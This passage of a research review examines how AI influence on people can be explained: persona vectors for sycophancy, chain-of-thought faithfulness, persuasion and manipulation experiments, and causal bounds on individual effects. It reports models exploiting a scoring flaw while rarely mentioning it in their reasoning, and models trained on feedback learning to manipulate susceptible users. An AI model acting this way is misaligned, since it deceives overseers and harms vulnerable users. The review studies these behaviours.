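Interpretability research, which tries to describe what goes on inside a trained model, has made some progress with sycophancy. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of internal activity linked to three traits, including sycophancy, in two small open models of seven and eight billion weights. An automated procedure wrote pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be sycophantic and one telling it not to be, and collected answers under each. The difference between the average internal activity in the two sets of answers gives a direction, a pattern that strengthens as the answers become more sycophantic.

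When the researchers added the pattern while the model was writing, its answers became more sycophantic, which showed that the direction could cause sycophancy as well as correlate with it. They also trained the models further on various datasets and measured how far each model's activity moved along the three directions. That movement correlated strongly with the change in the corresponding trait (0.76 to 0.97). A developer with such a tool could check an update for sycophancy before releasing it, even if users liked the update.

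The method begins with a description of the trait, so it would not reveal a tactic that nobody had described. It would have suited OpenAI's problem, since the company already knew about sycophancy. Another language model rated how sycophantic the answers were, so the results also depend on that model's ratings.

Other methods don't need a description in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at what it responds to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Polev and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a recommender that predicts the next item a person will choose. They found the features easier to interpret than the model's original internal dimensions, and they could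 change the model's recommendations by turning features up or down.

This research is closer to the video app's case than the work on chatbots is. A researcher might find a feature in the model that responds to crime serials and confirm that strengthening it makes the model recommend more of them. But the name "crime serials" only describes the items, so the researcher still wouldn't know how they affect the person who watches them, or whether the model recommends them because she enjoys them or because she can't stop watching.

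Researchers have only partial descriptions even of language models, which they have studied far more. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced chains of features through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each prompt was studied individually, and a general account of how the model treats its users would take much more work.

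In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider using interpretability during training, so that people could reward a model for its internal workings as well as its behavior. For example, people could give a model a lower reward if they saw that it was planning to deceive them. Ward and colleagues worry that this would give the model an incentive to obscure its internal workings, because training would reward internals that looked innocent. An interpretability tool that works well on a finished model may therefore become less reliable once developers use its results to train the model.

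All of this work explains the model's computation, but explaining the model's influence would also require studying people. A developer might know that an answer came from a strong sycophancy pattern and still not know whether the reader felt reassured, became more stubborn in an argument, or dismissed it. *Persona Vectors* varied the strength of the pattern and used software to score the text. The missing experiment would vary the pattern and measure the effect on readers. Persuasion researchers run similar experiments, but they usually start with the text rather than the model's internals.

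### Asking the model

Unlike a recommender, a chatbot can answer questions about itself. A user could ask whether it is flattering her, or read the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. If that reasoning reliably described what led to the answer, builders and users would have an easy way to notice the chatbot's influence.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers could infer that the hint had caused the switch, and they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in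 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

In a further test, the researchers trained a model in settings where a flaw in the scoring let it earn a high reward for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of the settings the exploit appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is closer to learned influence, because the model picked up the exploit in training without being told to use it.

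These were artificial tests with planted hints, and the models are no longer current. Models can often answer such questions without much reasoning, so the written steps may matter more in harder tasks. But the researchers knew what had changed the answer, so they could check the model's explanation in a way that a user who asks a chatbot why it praised her business plan cannot.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One chain of features estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from. Its explanation resembles those of the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, who gave plausible reasons for their choices that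 had little to do with the stockings' position, even though position had influenced them.

A chatbot's assurance that it isn't trying to keep someone talking is weak evidence either way. The model may have learned to give that assurance and, separately, to end its replies with a question that people tend to answer. Even a perfectly accurate self-report would explain only why the model wrote the question, not what led the user to answer it.

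### Whether a recommender can aim to be covert

A model that may have no concept of influence seems even less likely to have a concept of hidden influence. Commenters on the post by Ward and colleagues discuss this point. The post defines manipulation as intentional and covert influence and argues that content recommenders can fit the definition. Training typically rewards them for influencing the user by any means, including covert ones such as appealing to her biases and emotions. The post adds that it is unclear whether current systems are manipulative.

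Chris Lakin, one of the commenters, doubted that "covert" is a coherent thing for a recommender to optimise. He argued that anything could appeal to the biases and emotions of the wrong person, so he saw no way to distinguish covert from open influence without relying on subjective judgement or arbitrary social norms.

Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the post, replied that the recommender doesn't have to aim at covert means to end up using them. It may do so if they are the easiest path to reward and its training doesn't steer it away from them. Similarly, a route planner that minimises driving time can send lorries past a school because that road is fastest, even though it has no data about schools.

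Lakin wasn't sure that covert means could be distinguished from other means, and proposed defining manipulation through Markov blankets instead. A Markov blanket is a boundary in a causal model, and the outside can affect the inside only through it. A person's would include her senses and the processes by which she interprets what she perceives. Everitt objected that any information changes the brain, so all of it would seem to cross the boundary. Lakin replied with an analogy to a bacterium. Whatever the bacterium lets in through the channels in its membrane is fine, but anything that pierces the membrane is manipulation, or at least the irresistible kind.

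Everitt said this sounded like bypassing someone's rational deliberation, which was roughly what he had meant by "covert". If Lakin could define such bypassing properly, the definition would also distinguish covert means from other means. Everitt doubted that the blanket added much, because a manipulative video enters through the eyes and ears like any other video. Someone would still have to define the membrane so that the manipulative part of the information counts as going around it.

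Everitt's first reply seems right, even if the recommender's concepts are nothing like ours, since a system can be indifferent to a distinction it doesn't represent. But the reply assumes that somebody outside the system can draw the distinction, and Lakin's doubt was partly about that. If covertness depends on what a person is aware of, the same cliffhanger may be covert for a nurse who falls asleep to serials and open for a scriptwriter who knows exactly what it is for. The distinction needn't be arbitrary, because there are facts about what each of them knows, but those facts aren't in the viewing log. To train the recommender away from covert means, its builders would need to label each recommendation by whether the viewer understood how it would affect her, and often the builders don't understand its effect on her themselves.

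## Experiments in which the influence was learned first and explained afterwards

To study influence that nobody designed, researchers can let a system learn it in an experiment and then work out what the system did. Unlike someone who watches the video app from outside, they can compare people who interacted with the system with people who didn't, and they can change one thing about the system and run the experiment again. Even so, most of these experiments show how much people changed far more clearly than why.

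### Steering players in simple games

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) trained a program to steer people's choices in simple computer games. The paper started with neural networks that imitate human players by predicting their next move. *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) had trained such networks on the choices of 101 people, about two thirds of them patients with depression, who repeatedly picked one of two options. The method needs few assumptions about how people learn, but for the same reason it doesn't supply a readable theory of it.

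A second program, the adversary, practised against the imitation players and earned a reward when one of them made the choice the researchers had targeted. It then played against real people.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options, and the adversary decided on each round which options would carry a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each option over the whole game, but it still led people to prefer the option it was targeting.

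The researchers then found that part of its tactic was to place the other option's rewards on rounds when the player was likely to choose the target anyway, so that she never saw them. Suppose each option carries ten rewards, and a player collects eight from the target and two from the other. She will reasonably conclude that the target gives more rewards. Watching her screen more closely wouldn't have helped, because it didn't show the rewards she missed.

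This is close to a full explanation, which is possible because the game is so small. The adversary has only a few possible moves on each round, all of them are recorded, and the researchers can replay the game against the imitation players as often as they like. How people respond is also familiar, since they tend to repeat what was rewarded. The approach also worked in a game where people had to hold back a key press and in one where they invested money with the adversary. A chatbot has far more possible moves, as does a recommender choosing among millions of videos.

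### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. The treatment group discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told which position to argue for. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average final agreement between this group and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

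In some of them, a reward model chose the chatbot's replies. The researchers had trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much people's opinions would change. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The system therefore selected replies directly for opinion change, and nobody told the reward model what makes a reply persuasive.

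For open-source models, this selection added 2.32 points on average. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model with eight billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that commercial developers had already trained heavily, it added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and his co-authors suggest that these models produce more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model with less to choose from.

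The researchers also trained the open-source models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added only 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that the models copied everything in those conversations, not just what made them persuasive, and some may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. The reward model must have learned something more specific, but its success doesn't show what that was.

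The journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the same main figures in its abstract, including the sample size, the number of models, and increases in persuasiveness of up to 51% from training after the initial stage and 27% from the choice of instructions.

### How much of the gain comes from extra facts

To find out what made the conversations persuasive, the researchers had randomly given each model one of eight sets of instructions. One set called for facts and evidence. Others called for techniques from theories of persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views before arguing with them. A basic set contained only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

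The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, moving people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. The correlation was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

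The reward model also increased the number of claims. With the open-source models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. If each was worth 0.30 points, then

1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

which is about 15% of the 2.32 points that the reward model added. The same sum is possible for the commercial models in the third experiment.

| Models whose replies the reward model chose | Points gained | Claims added | Claims added × 0.30 | Share of the gain |
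|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source, second experiment | 2.32 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 15% |
| Commercial, third experiment | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 12% |

By this calculation, the number of claims explains a small part of the reward model's effect. For it to explain the whole gain with the open-source models, each claim would have to add about two points, nearly seven times the estimate.

This estimate is rough, mainly because the 0.30 comes from comparing different instructions, whereas the reward model chose among replies written under the same instructions. A model told to use facts probably also changes its tone and the order of its arguments, so some of the 0.30 may come from those changes. The reward model may also have favoured replies whose claims answered what the person had just said. Such claims could each add far more than 0.30 points, but a simple count would treat them like any others.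 The 95% interval for the 0.30 runs from 0.23 to 0.38 points per claim, which gives a total of anywhere from 0.26 to 0.44 points, before allowing for error in the 1.15.

By the paper's own estimate, claims seem to account for much more of the persuasion. The paper finds that the number of claims explains 44% of the variability in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. To get these figures, the researchers predicted the average number of claims in each condition from features such as the model and the instructions. They then checked how well these predictions accounted for differences in opinion, compared with the best predictions they could make using any method.

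This doesn't contradict the sum, because the 44% covers differences of every kind, including those between instructions and between large and small models. Some of these involve large changes in the number of claims. For example, a newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Claims could explain much of the difference between conditions like these and still explain little of what the reward model added. The 44% also includes the effects of anything that tends to increase along with claims, such as a confident tone or longer messages. It measures how well claims predict persuasion, so it is at best a rough upper limit on how much persuasion they cause.

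The researchers directly tested one rival explanation, that the models persuaded people by making things up. This was plausible because the reward model had lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. When told to use fabricated information, the largest Llama model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use information. In these experiments, the falsehoods look more like a by-product of saying a lot than a reason people changed their minds.

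### An unexplained difference between two versions of GPT-4o

The largest effect of training in these experiments came from a change made by OpenAI, not by the researchers. In a head-to-head test, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.50 points further than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size and attribute the difference to the training that OpenAI carried out after the initial stage. For comparison, they predict that a model built with a hundred times the computing power of the largest current models would gain 3.19 points.

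Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed. The newer model was most persuasive when it made many factual claims, which helps explain how it persuaded people. The share of its claims that were accurate was also about 12.5 percentage points lower. But this doesn't explain why the training produced a model that argues this way. OpenAI might, for instance, have rewarded answers that people found thorough and got a better political persuader as a side effect. It could look for the cause by comparing intermediate versions of the model, but it would first have to think to measure political persuasion. Its later experience with flattery suggests that this is easy to miss.

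### Slowing the chatbot down to human speed

If the number of claims matters, limiting how much a chatbot can say should make it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The researchers instructed the models to use the information strategy that had worked best in 2025, so the study tested the earlier explanation and was not a new case of learned influence. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

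The models were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced. These groups included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues themselves and researched them in advance. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately.

In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the models to the debaters' length and speed. These models made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted ones, and were 4.2 points less persuasive. Their estimated advantage over the best human group fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

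This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the quantity of text themselves and persuasion fell. But they changed length, speed and the number of claims together. People who talked to the restricted models rated their arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, as the theory predicts. They also felt less understood, enjoyed the conversation less, and found the chatbot more human-like. Ratings that concerned information fell most, so information is the most likely cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

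The average number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which counts against length alone as the explanation. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer statistically detectable.

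The results also complicate the earlier calculation. The restricted models made about 25 fewer claims and lost 4.2 points, or roughly 0.17 points per claim, which is little more than half of the 2025 figure. Early claims may add more than later ones. The 2026 paper plots claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling has the same effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.6 points. If the open-source models in 2025 started from 5.6 claims, the average across those experiments, another 1.15 claims would be about a quarter of a doubling and would add some 0.7 points, or 30% of the reward model's gain instead of 15%. This estimate combines two studies with different models and participants, so it is no more reliable than the first. Both estimates leave more than half of the gain unexplained.

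Even a perfect relationship between claims and persuasion would leave open how claims act on people. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities that their data can't separate:

- each claim adds a little to the case
- a larger number of claims makes it more likely that one of them is the argument a particular person finds convincing
- people take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one

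Whether the influence is covert depends largely on which of these explanations is right. If each claim adds a little, or one argument persuades her, the person is responding to reasons she has read and could repeat. If the number of claims itself sways her, she may believe that the arguments convinced her when an equally long list of worse ones would have done the same. She would then know everything the chatbot said and still misunderstand why she changed her mind, like the shoppers who praised the fabric of the stockings.

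Participants were poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that it had lied or made things up. They could have been only counting arguments, or they could have weighed each claim carefully but been unable to check it during the conversation. The result is consistent with both.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The models had kept about 14% of their effect, and human persuaders about 5%. This is evidence against the idea that long, rapid messages worked by leaving people no time to argue back. Opinions formed with little thought tend not to last, so the models' effect might then have been expected to fade faster than the humans'. The evidence is weak, though, because so little of either effect remained.

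The researchers also had an unusual chance to see what people can do with an explanation. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them the model's instructions, which of their own conversations had worked, and what the model would have said at any point. The debaters then knew, as far as anyone could tell them, how the AI was persuading people, but they couldn't type fast enough to copy it. They made 54% more claims, which was only about 1.6 more per conversation, and their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

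The attempt to find a mechanism was less successful for donations. In the last experiment, one of the models and 18 professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Afterwards, people rated their conversation partner on seven possible mechanisms, including emotional appeals, anticipated regret, and facts about what a donation achieves. They rated the model higher on all seven, so the ratings can't identify which mechanism explains its advantage. The paper notes that the ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

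### Counting known tactics

Another way to explain an influence is to check which manipulative tactics from a predefined list a system used. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this with the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants, from the United States, Britain and India, made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements.

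A third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The others talked to a version of Gemini with a hidden goal, such as getting them to prefer a riskier fund. In one condition, called explicit steering, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The influence came from these instructions, not training, but the study is a good test of whether a list of tactics can explain an outcome.

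The list had eight entries, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, and "othering", which means turning people against an outside group. Another language model searched the conversations about public policy for these tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without it.

The explicitly steered model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies, but the outcomes were often much the same. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between them. In the investment task, explicit steering did more to strengthen beliefs that people already leaned towards, but it didn't make significantly more people switch sides or stake their bonus money. It did make more people switch in the supplement task, where the other version was unusually weak.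 The researchers didn't count the tactics used in the investment and supplement tasks, so any link between tactics and outcomes there is a guess.

Individual tactics had mixed associations with people's decisions. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Othering and casting doubt on a person's surroundings, such as the sources she relied on, were correlated with more change in beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues revised these correlations after discovering an error in their data. They didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made, so some of the correlations may be due to chance.

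The direction of cause is also unclear. Guilt may put people off, or the model may have used it when someone was already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped slightly. To tell which, researchers would have to randomize when the model uses guilt, as the 2025 experiments did with whole sets of instructions. The order of events in a transcript isn't enough, because a person may begin to resist before writing anything that shows it.

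The version without explicit instructions changed people's minds about as often, while using far fewer of the listed tactics. This may mean that manipulative tactics don't work very well in a short conversation with a paid volunteer, which would be reassuring. It could also mean that what changed people's minds in that version was mostly something the list doesn't cover, which may have been ordinary argument or a ninth tactic that nobody has named.

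### Tactics aimed at a few users

A learned tactic can also be hard to find when a system uses it on very few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else.

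Training had rewarded only approval. Different tactics earned approval from different users, so training produced a policy that treated users differently. The researchers could recognise this because they had created the susceptible users and knew how to tell them apart. A company with real users would have to discover which of them were susceptible, to what, and what signs revealed it.

Ordinary checks could easily miss this kind of influence. Suppose a model manipulates half of the susceptible 2% and nobody else. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations would find one bad one on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. An average over all the conversations would also barely change. If the reviewer does find a bad conversation, she may take it for an odd lapse unless she can compare it with other conversations with similar people.

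The study used simulated users, so it shows what a training process can learn to do, not how real people respond. Programmers made the simulated users easy to manipulate, and manipulation that works on them might fail on a lonely teenager or work much better. The study is the reverse of the persuasion experiments in that it explains the policy fairly well, at least in outline, but involves no human psychology.

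### Predicting a change of mind from the transcript

If researchers understood how a chatbot changes people's beliefs, they should be able to predict from a conversation roughly how much the person's belief changed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it or getting them to spend money, while in others its hidden aim was meant to benefit them. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

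The researchers first applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging how ethical a persuader is. Eight of the nine resulting scores had no detectable relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Shen and colleagues stress that the methods are still useful because they detect manipulative language, which may be wrong to use even when it fails to persuade.

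Next, the researchers asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Shen and her co-authors take this as a sign that the conversation contains meaningful information about how far people will move, which is probably true. But the models were typically off by 20 to 22 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so always guessing the average change would have been almost as accurate. The first rating also helps by itself, because a person who starts at 95 can rise by at most 5 points but can fall much further. Without a prediction based on that rating alone, it's hard to know how much the models learned from the conversations.

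Information about the person did little to improve the predictions. Three of the four models predicted about as well, or slightly worse, without her age, background and personality scores as with them, and only one clearly improved. Predictions were most accurate when the chatbot combined personal details with a harmful aim, and least accurate when it combined them with a helpful one. The researchers suggest that overt persuasion is easier to read. If so, an observer would do worst with the subtle influence that people are least likely to notice themselves.

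All of these observers were language models without special training for the task. The reward model from 2025 was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, and it predicted well enough to make chatbots more persuasive. Ranking a dozen replies somewhat better than chance at each turn was enough to increase persuasion on average, even if the model wasn't accurate about any one person. This is why a system can be good at influencing people while its builders and outside observers remain bad at explaining or predicting what happened in a given conversation.

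Researchers trying to explain learned influence after the fact have so far found correlates, such as the number of claims, and a few partial causes that they confirmed by changing them, such as the amount of text a chatbot can send. Only in the simplest games have they come near a full account of how the system's choices led to the person's. Knowing a partial cause can still help users. A company could truthfully tell them that its chatbot persuades people partly by making many factual claims very quickly, some of them wrong. A user who knew this could ask for one argument at a time and check it. But if a reward model had picked the replies, most of the persuasive effect this added might come from something that neither the user nor the company could name.

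## Influence that shows only in the statistics of a population

The persuasion experiments measured how far people moved on average. They could not show how much of any one participant's change was due to the chatbot, because nobody knew how far she would have moved without the conversation. Better interpretability tools would not help, since they describe the system and not what she would have done without it.

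### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the video app introduces a new feed with more serials, and the company wants to know whether the feed leads people to subscribe in the following month. Statisticians describe each user by two potential outcomes. Y₁ is what she does if she gets the new feed, and Y₀ is what she does if she keeps the old one, with 1 for subscribing and 0 for not. The individual effect is Y₁ − Y₀, which is 1 if the new feed leads her to subscribe, −1 if it keeps her from subscribing, and 0 if she would have done the same with either feed.

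She has only one feed that month. If it is the new one, the company observes Y₁ but not Y₀, which is what she would have done with the old feed. Giving her the old feed a month later doesn't reveal Y₀, because by then she has seen the serials and may already have subscribed. So nobody can observe the individual effect, however much data they have.

The average effect is much easier to find, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

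mean(Y₁ − Y₀) = mean(Y₁) − mean(Y₀)

The two averages on the right can come from different people. If the company assigns the feeds at random, the two groups will be alike except for chance differences, so each group shows roughly what the other would have done with the other feed. The company can then subtract one average from the other to estimate the average effect, without learning the effect on any one person.

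### A change from 10.0% to 10.4%

Suppose 10.0% of users subscribe with the old feed and 10.4% with the new one. With a million users, the new feed produces 0.004 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 more subscriptions.

A small experiment would probably miss this. With 1,000 people in each group, the company should expect 104 subscriptions against 100, but chance alone typically moves that difference by 13 or 14 in either direction. Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect (5% significance) and detects a real effect 80% of the time (80% power). For this difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

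n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.100 × 0.900 + 0.104 × 0.896) / 0.004² ≈ 90,000

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%. A large platform can easily put 180,000 users into an experiment, but a university team usually can't.

A viewer's diary could not reveal the effect, even if she wrote down everything she watched, how she felt about it and why she subscribed, because it would cover only one month with one feed. Pooling the diaries of everyone who had the new feed would show that 10.4% of them subscribed, but finding the feed's effect would still require comparing them with people who didn't have it. The effect is therefore population-level influence, which appears in the statistics of many people but not in anyone's own experience.

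### How likely it is that the feed made the difference

A viewer who got the new feed and subscribed might ask whether she would have subscribed anyway. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much data can tell her. They use the probability of necessity (PN), which here is the probability that someone who had the new feed and subscribed would not have subscribed without it. If p₁ is the share who subscribe with the new feed and p₀ the share who subscribe with the old one, a randomised experiment gives

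(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower bound is 0.004 / 0.104 = 3.8%, and the upper bound is 0.104 / 0.104 = 100%. Tian and Pearl show that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. The table shows why, with three populations of 1,000 users that would all give the same experimental result.

| Population | Subscribe with either feed | Only with the new feed | Only with the old feed | With neither | PN |
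|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody put off | 100 | 4 | 0 | 896 | 3.8% |
| Some put off | 50 | 54 | 50 | 846 | 52% |
| All former subscribers put off | 0 | 104 | 100 | 796 | 100% |

In every row, 104 people subscribe with the new feed and 100 with the old one.

The new feed would produce the 3.8% if it slightly raised every viewer's interest in subscribing, and each viewer subscribed once that interest passed a threshold. In every thousand viewers, four who were just below the threshold would now pass it. The other hundred subscribers had already passed it.

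The 100% figure is possible only if the new feed has strong effects in opposite directions that nearly cancel. In that case, the feed causes 104 people to subscribe who otherwise would not have, and stops all 100 who would have. It changes the decisions of about a fifth of users, while the company's report shows a rise of 0.4 percentage points.

If the new feed puts nobody off subscribing, the probability is exactly 3.8%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It may be reasonable for a poison, but it is doubtful for a feed, because some viewers dislike serials. The 100% is also far-fetched, because the feed would have to drive away everyone who would otherwise have subscribed. The truth is probably much nearer the bottom of the range, but this is a guess based on what people are like, and the experiment can't confirm it.

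Courts deal with similar uncertainty when someone blames an illness on a chemical. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether exposure more than doubles the risk. If it does, the lower bound on PN is above 50%, so the exposure more probably than not made the difference. The new feed multiplies the chance of subscribing by only 1.04. It may still have made the difference for this viewer, since PN could be above 50%, but she can't establish that from the experiment.

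### What more data can add

Data on what people choose for themselves can narrow the bounds. Suppose the company lets everyone pick a feed. Half pick the new one, and 16% of them subscribe, compared with 8% of those who keep the old one.

The experiment showed that 10.0% of all users would subscribe if everyone had the old feed. The half who prefer the old feed subscribe at 8%, so the half who prefer the new one would have to subscribe at 12% under the old feed for the average to be 10.0%. With the new feed, they subscribe at 16%. So at least 4 of every 16 subscribers who chose the new feed, or 25%, subscribed because of it.

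The same reasoning implies that the new feed would lower subscriptions among people who prefer the old one. If everyone had the new feed, 10.4% would subscribe, which implies a rate of 4.8% among the people who prefer the old feed. The new feed would therefore raise subscriptions by 4 points among people who want it and lower them by 3.2 points among people who don't. These effects mostly cancel, so the experiment shows an average increase of only 0.4 points. This assumes people respond to a feed the same way whether they chose it or the company assigned it.

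Tian and Pearl give a more extreme example, an invented experiment in which a drug appears to raise deaths only from 14 to 16 per thousand. When they add data on who chooses to take the drug, the probability that it killed a particular patient who took it and died rises to 100%. They picked the numbers to produce this result, by having everyone who would die without the drug choose not to take it.

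Additional measurements of the people in a study can also narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose some viewers are so loyal that 95.0% subscribe with the old feed and 95.4% with the new one. The average effect is again 0.4 points, but for a loyal viewer who subscribes with the new feed, the probability that the feed made the difference is between 0.4% and 5.2%. She can be fairly confident that it didn't, because nearly everyone like her subscribes anyway. If an act is rare in every group, the upper bound stays at 100% however finely the company divides its users.

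*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how incomplete knowledge of what causes what can tighten these bounds. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) prove formulas for sharp bounds on treatments and outcomes with many possible values, such as several versions of a feed or the number of hours someone watches. A sharp bound is the narrowest that the data and assumptions allow, but it may still be too wide for a user to learn much about herself.

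### When opinions move and the polls do not

An average effect of 0.4 points shows up in a population's statistics, but some influence may not. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) describes a mathematical model in which a recommender changes nearly everyone's opinion while the population's statistics stay the same.

In the model, each opinion is a number that changes step by step:

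next opinion = α × starting opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommendation

Here α measures how attached people are to their initial opinion, and β measures how slowly their opinion changes. The recommender's only information about a person's opinion is a reward, such as clicks, that is higher when a recommendation is closer to that opinion. It usually repeats the recommendation that has produced the most reward so far, but occasionally picks one at random.

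In the simplest version, the recommender makes one random recommendation to each person and repeats it forever. If people have no attachment to their starting view (α = 0), each person's opinion gradually moves all the way to the recommendation. Suppose starting opinions and recommendations both come from the same bell curve (a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ). Each person then ends up at a random point on that curve, so the final distribution of opinions is identical to the original.

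But a person who started at x₀ and received the recommendation u₀ has moved by u₀ − x₀. Since x₀ and u₀ are independent and both have mean 0, the mean squared shift is

E[(u₀ − x₀)²] = E[u₀²] + E[x₀²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Suppose opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and then change as if everyone had swapped opinions with a stranger. The typical shift (the square root of the mean squared shift) would be √200, or about 14 points, but polls taken before and after would show the same average and the same spread.

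The exact result holds only if α = 0. If people's final opinions keep even a little of their starting view, the population's opinions become somewhat more alike. With a 10% weight on the starting view, the spread in this example falls from 10 to about 9.1 points. A poll could easily miss that change, even though the typical shift is still about 12.7 points. With a 50% weight, the spread falls to about 7 points, which a careful poll would detect.

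Lanzetti and his co-authors also simulated recommenders that keep exploring, with starting opinions spread evenly instead of in a bell curve. When attachment was weak, the settings that changed individuals most tended to change the population least. This pattern faded as attachment grew.

None of this is evidence about real people. The model leaves out conversations between users, and a real recommender would rarely show someone random material forever. But the model shows that stable opinion poll results can't rule out large changes in individuals.

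Even a randomised experiment could miss those changes if it compared only the two groups' final opinions, because the distributions would match. Researchers would have to survey the same people before and after. If opinions moved by 14 points with the recommender and by 3 without it, that would show the recommender was moving people. Researchers still couldn't treat each person's shift as the recommender's effect on her. As Carroll and colleagues point out, people also change without being manipulated, so a person's starting view is a poor substitute for what she would have thought without the recommender.

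### Experiments on real feeds

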